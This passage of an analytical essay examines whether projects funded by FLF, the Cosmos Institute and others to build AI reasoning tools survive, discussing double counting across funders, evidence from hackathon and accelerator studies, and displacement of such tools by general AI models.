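De Font-Reaulx was both an FLF fellow and a Cosmos grantee. DeliberationBench, by Hewitt and colleagues, acknowledges support from FLF, the Institute for Humane Studies, and a joint grant from Cosmos and FIRE. If each of these four funders counted Sophron as a success, a reader who added up their reports would count the same new organisation four times.

The Cosmos Institute wrote that the grant work inspired Sophron, and FLF could fairly make a similar claim about the fellowship. But the Cosmos announcement doesn't mention FLF, so its readers would have no reason to suspect an overlap.

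Asking what would have happened without each funder doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a study costs $30,000, and three funders give $20,000, $10,000 and $10,000. The study would still have gone ahead if either of the smaller funders had given nothing, so judging each funder separately would give those two no credit, even though the study needed at least one of them.

The actual amounts aren't public, but the experiment was probably too expensive for one ordinary Cosmos grant. If each of its 4,088 participants spent 20 minutes on it at $12 an hour, their pay alone would have been about $16,000, and most Cosmos grants are $10,000 or less. The combined funding may therefore have allowed a larger study than Cosmos would usually have paid for alone. That would be a good result for both programs, but it wouldn't show up in a simple count of successes.

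The projects also share people. Maximilian Kroner Dale worked on both Polis 2.0 and DeliberationBench. DeliberationBench lists him, Hewitt and a third author as equal contributors, so credit for the paper has to be divided among authors as well as funders.

Funders could avoid most double counting by publishing each project's other sources of money, along with the date and purpose of each grant. A shared list with one row per project would also work. Readers could then see that Sophron is one organisation with several backers who paid for different things.

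### FLF's plans after the fellowship

The same reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether FLF planned more fellowships or would concentrate on its existing projects. According to the reply, FLF was considering more but was "currently uncertain". FLF does not appear to have announced a second fellowship since.

In June 2026 FLF launched the prize contest instead. It set aside roughly $200,000 for prizes, between a tenth and a fifth of Longterm Wiki's estimate of the fellowship's cost.

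The contest asked for something narrower, methods for investigating disputed questions, and FLF may have decided that a competition suited that task better. Running a contest therefore doesn't mean that FLF judged the fellowship a failure, and it could still run another one. But a contest does much less to help projects survive, because entrants don't get three months of pay, a shared office or steady advice.

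FLF's contest instead offers a chance of more work. FLF estimated a 75% chance of making a further offer, but only for entries that won $50,000. Lewis, who won $5,000, writes about encouragement but doesn't mention an offer. FLF could make its contest far easier to judge by publishing how many winners received offers, how many accepted, and what they were doing a year later.

### Older programs

Research on earlier hackathons gives some idea of what to expect. In *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (2020), Alexander Nolte, Irene-Angelica Chounta and James Herbsleb studied a large set of projects from many events and found that a considerable number continued afterward. Winning projects were more likely to continue in the short term. Long-term continuation depended more on whether the team had a range of skills and intended to reach more people. Projects with a burst of work just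 after the event were less likely to last.

On that evidence, the outlook for the 2025 hackathon's projects is mixed at best. Seven of the nine had a single maker, and the other two had a pair. One person may have several skills, but few people equally enjoy training models, designing interfaces and finding users. The study is also a reason not to assume that the three winners are the most likely to survive long term.

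Start-up accelerators, which give young companies money and advice for a fixed period, are closer to FLF's fellowship. Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee studied Start-Up Chile, a government accelerator, in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (2018). The program ranked its applicants, so the researchers could compare companies just above the cutoff with similar ones just below it. Money and office space alone had no detectable effect on how the companies did. Companies that also received coaching and regular check-ins did better.

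If this carries over, the expert guidance in FLF's fellowship may have mattered more than the stipend, and the thinkers Cosmos introduces to its grantees may matter more than the $10,000. It may not carry over completely, because a start-up can measure its progress in sales, which someone building a public record of evidence may not have.

FLF and Cosmos could still use the method by following up with applicants they narrowly rejected. FLF's fellowship had only about 30 places, so few applicants would have been close to the cutoff. Cosmos has made far more grants and would learn more from the comparison, if it kept its reviewers' rankings.

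OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program is the closest counterpart to FLF's deliberation projects. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to influence how AI systems behave. In January 2024 OpenAI said it would set up its own team to build on the results. Most of the hackathon's projects had no such team to develop their ideas if a prototype lapsed, but OpenAI's arrangement also left the ideas dependent on one company's priorities. Tracing all ten teams would be a useful next step, because three years is long enough to tell which projects continued after the funded work was finished.

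### Why projects stop

Many tools never find users. The person who answered questions in Forethought's newsletter linked this "distribution/adoption challenge" to the wider challenge of mobilising attention, effort and money. Tools for reasoning face a particular difficulty because people seldom look for something that will make them doubt their conclusions. HowTruthful has a milder version of the same problem. Lewis has described it at different times as a tool for making decisions, for persuasion and for collecting one's thoughts, and admits that its value isn't obvious to someone who looks at it.

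A project that does find users needs money after the first grant. Cosmos planned to show the best projects from its first truth-seeking cohort at a symposium in Austin, which could introduce grantees to later funders. Bi writes in *Introducing Cosmos* that it also has a for-profit sibling, Cosmos Holdings, which incubates and invests in start-ups. Bi says the incubation side builds on in-house ideas, so the investment side would suit grantees better.

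However, investors need a return. Developers can charge for a learning app, but probably not many readers would pay for a neutral map of the evidence on COVID's origins. So the projects with the best case for charitable money at the start are also the least likely to find an investor afterwards. If charities fund only prototypes, the tools that the market wouldn't have built will tend not to survive.

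Makers also have other commitments. According to the Cosmos Institute's short biographies, at least eight of the 27 projects in the Cosmos cohort came from students, professors or postdoctoral researchers, and others came from people already running companies or working as engineers. A project can lose these people even if no one hires them away, because they were never fully available. It is much easier to fit a 90-day prototype around a doctorate or a job than two years of fixing bugs.

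A project can also survive through its maker's job. Seref Yarar proposed Index Network as a co-founder of an organisation with the same name, so there was already an organisation to continue the work. Panda Smith, who helped build the hackathon's retraction detector, worked at Elicit, a company whose product helps people search research papers. If Elicit adopted the detector's method, the idea could reach far more people even if the public demo disappeared. Such a project would look dead at the first level of the count, which is one reason to ask makers as well as check links.

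### When a general model does the same job

Unlike most software, an AI tool can also become redundant when the general model behind it improves, because users may get much the same result by asking the model directly. One of the seven headings in FLF's *Judging Criteria* covered whether an entry was better than a deep-research tool or a thorough investigation with Claude Code. An entry that was better in July 2026 may no longer be better a year later.

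Deep Future looks vulnerable to competition from general agents. It takes users through seven stages of scenario planning, which a strong agent could probably follow from a page of instructions. Deep Future's maker would have to offer something else, such as better judgment about which forces matter or a record of how earlier scenarios turned out. Squaretable has a similar problem, because a user can ask a chatbot for a table with weights and a total.

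Other projects depend on things that a better model doesn't supply. X can show a Community Note only if people with different views have rated it. A negotiator may use a weaker AI mediator if both sides trust the organisation that runs it. TLM-1 had to learn from dated documents. These advantages don't protect every maker, because a platform's owner can build its own version. X's own bot now writes about half of the visible notes, which leaves less room for the bot that FLF funded.

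HowTruthful's design should age fairly well. Its AI instructions run on the user's own agent, so it improves whenever the agent gets better at splitting a video into separate claims, and Lewis doesn't have to rebuild it. FLF was looking for this quality when it asked whether a method would improve with better AI.

A displaced tool was not necessarily a failure. If a free chatbot does the job as well, users have lost nothing, and the tool may have helped them in the months before the chatbot caught up. That early benefit was the main argument for funding such tools, but it depends on people having used them during those months, and few of these projects have any record of use.

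Researchers also seldom test whether general models have displaced these tools, though it is easy to assume they have. A researcher could give an archived tool and a current general model the same 50 questions, then ask judges to compare the answers without knowing which was which. If the judges preferred the old tool's answers to some questions, its method would be worth reviving with a new model.

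### What might outlast the code

Defenders of these programs can reply that code was never the main product. Manifund's organisers wrote that part of the aim of any event is to bring people together and keep them in contact. They had some success in bringing people together, and two of them, Chen and Andreas Stuhlmüller, later gave FLF feedback on its contest. But the two already knew each other, so the hackathon didn't create that connection.

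Lewis reports that some members of the contest's chat group stayed after the contest ended. A count of surviving prototypes would not include those contacts or Lewis's change of mind about using AI.

Sophron also supports the reply, since work on one study seems to have led to an organisation with a wider purpose. Duderstadt is another example. After modelling how words change over time, Duderstadt received a new grant to trace how beliefs and phrases spread. A strict count would record the second project as a new start, although it clearly draws on skills from the first.

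Almost any failed project teaches its maker something, so a funder can use this reply to excuse any result. The reply becomes useful when the funder decides in advance what should happen. For skills, FLF or Cosmos could check after two years what share of participants still work on tools for reasoning, and compare it with the share among applicants it narrowly rejected. If the shares are about the same, the participants would probably have done the work anyway.

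To measure contacts, the funder could record whom each participant knew on the first day and count later projects between people who met through the program. To track ideas, it could look for other teams that reuse a method and credit its source. DeliberationBench is a good candidate for this because Hewitt and colleagues published their code and data, so a team with no connection to them could rerun the experiment on newer models.
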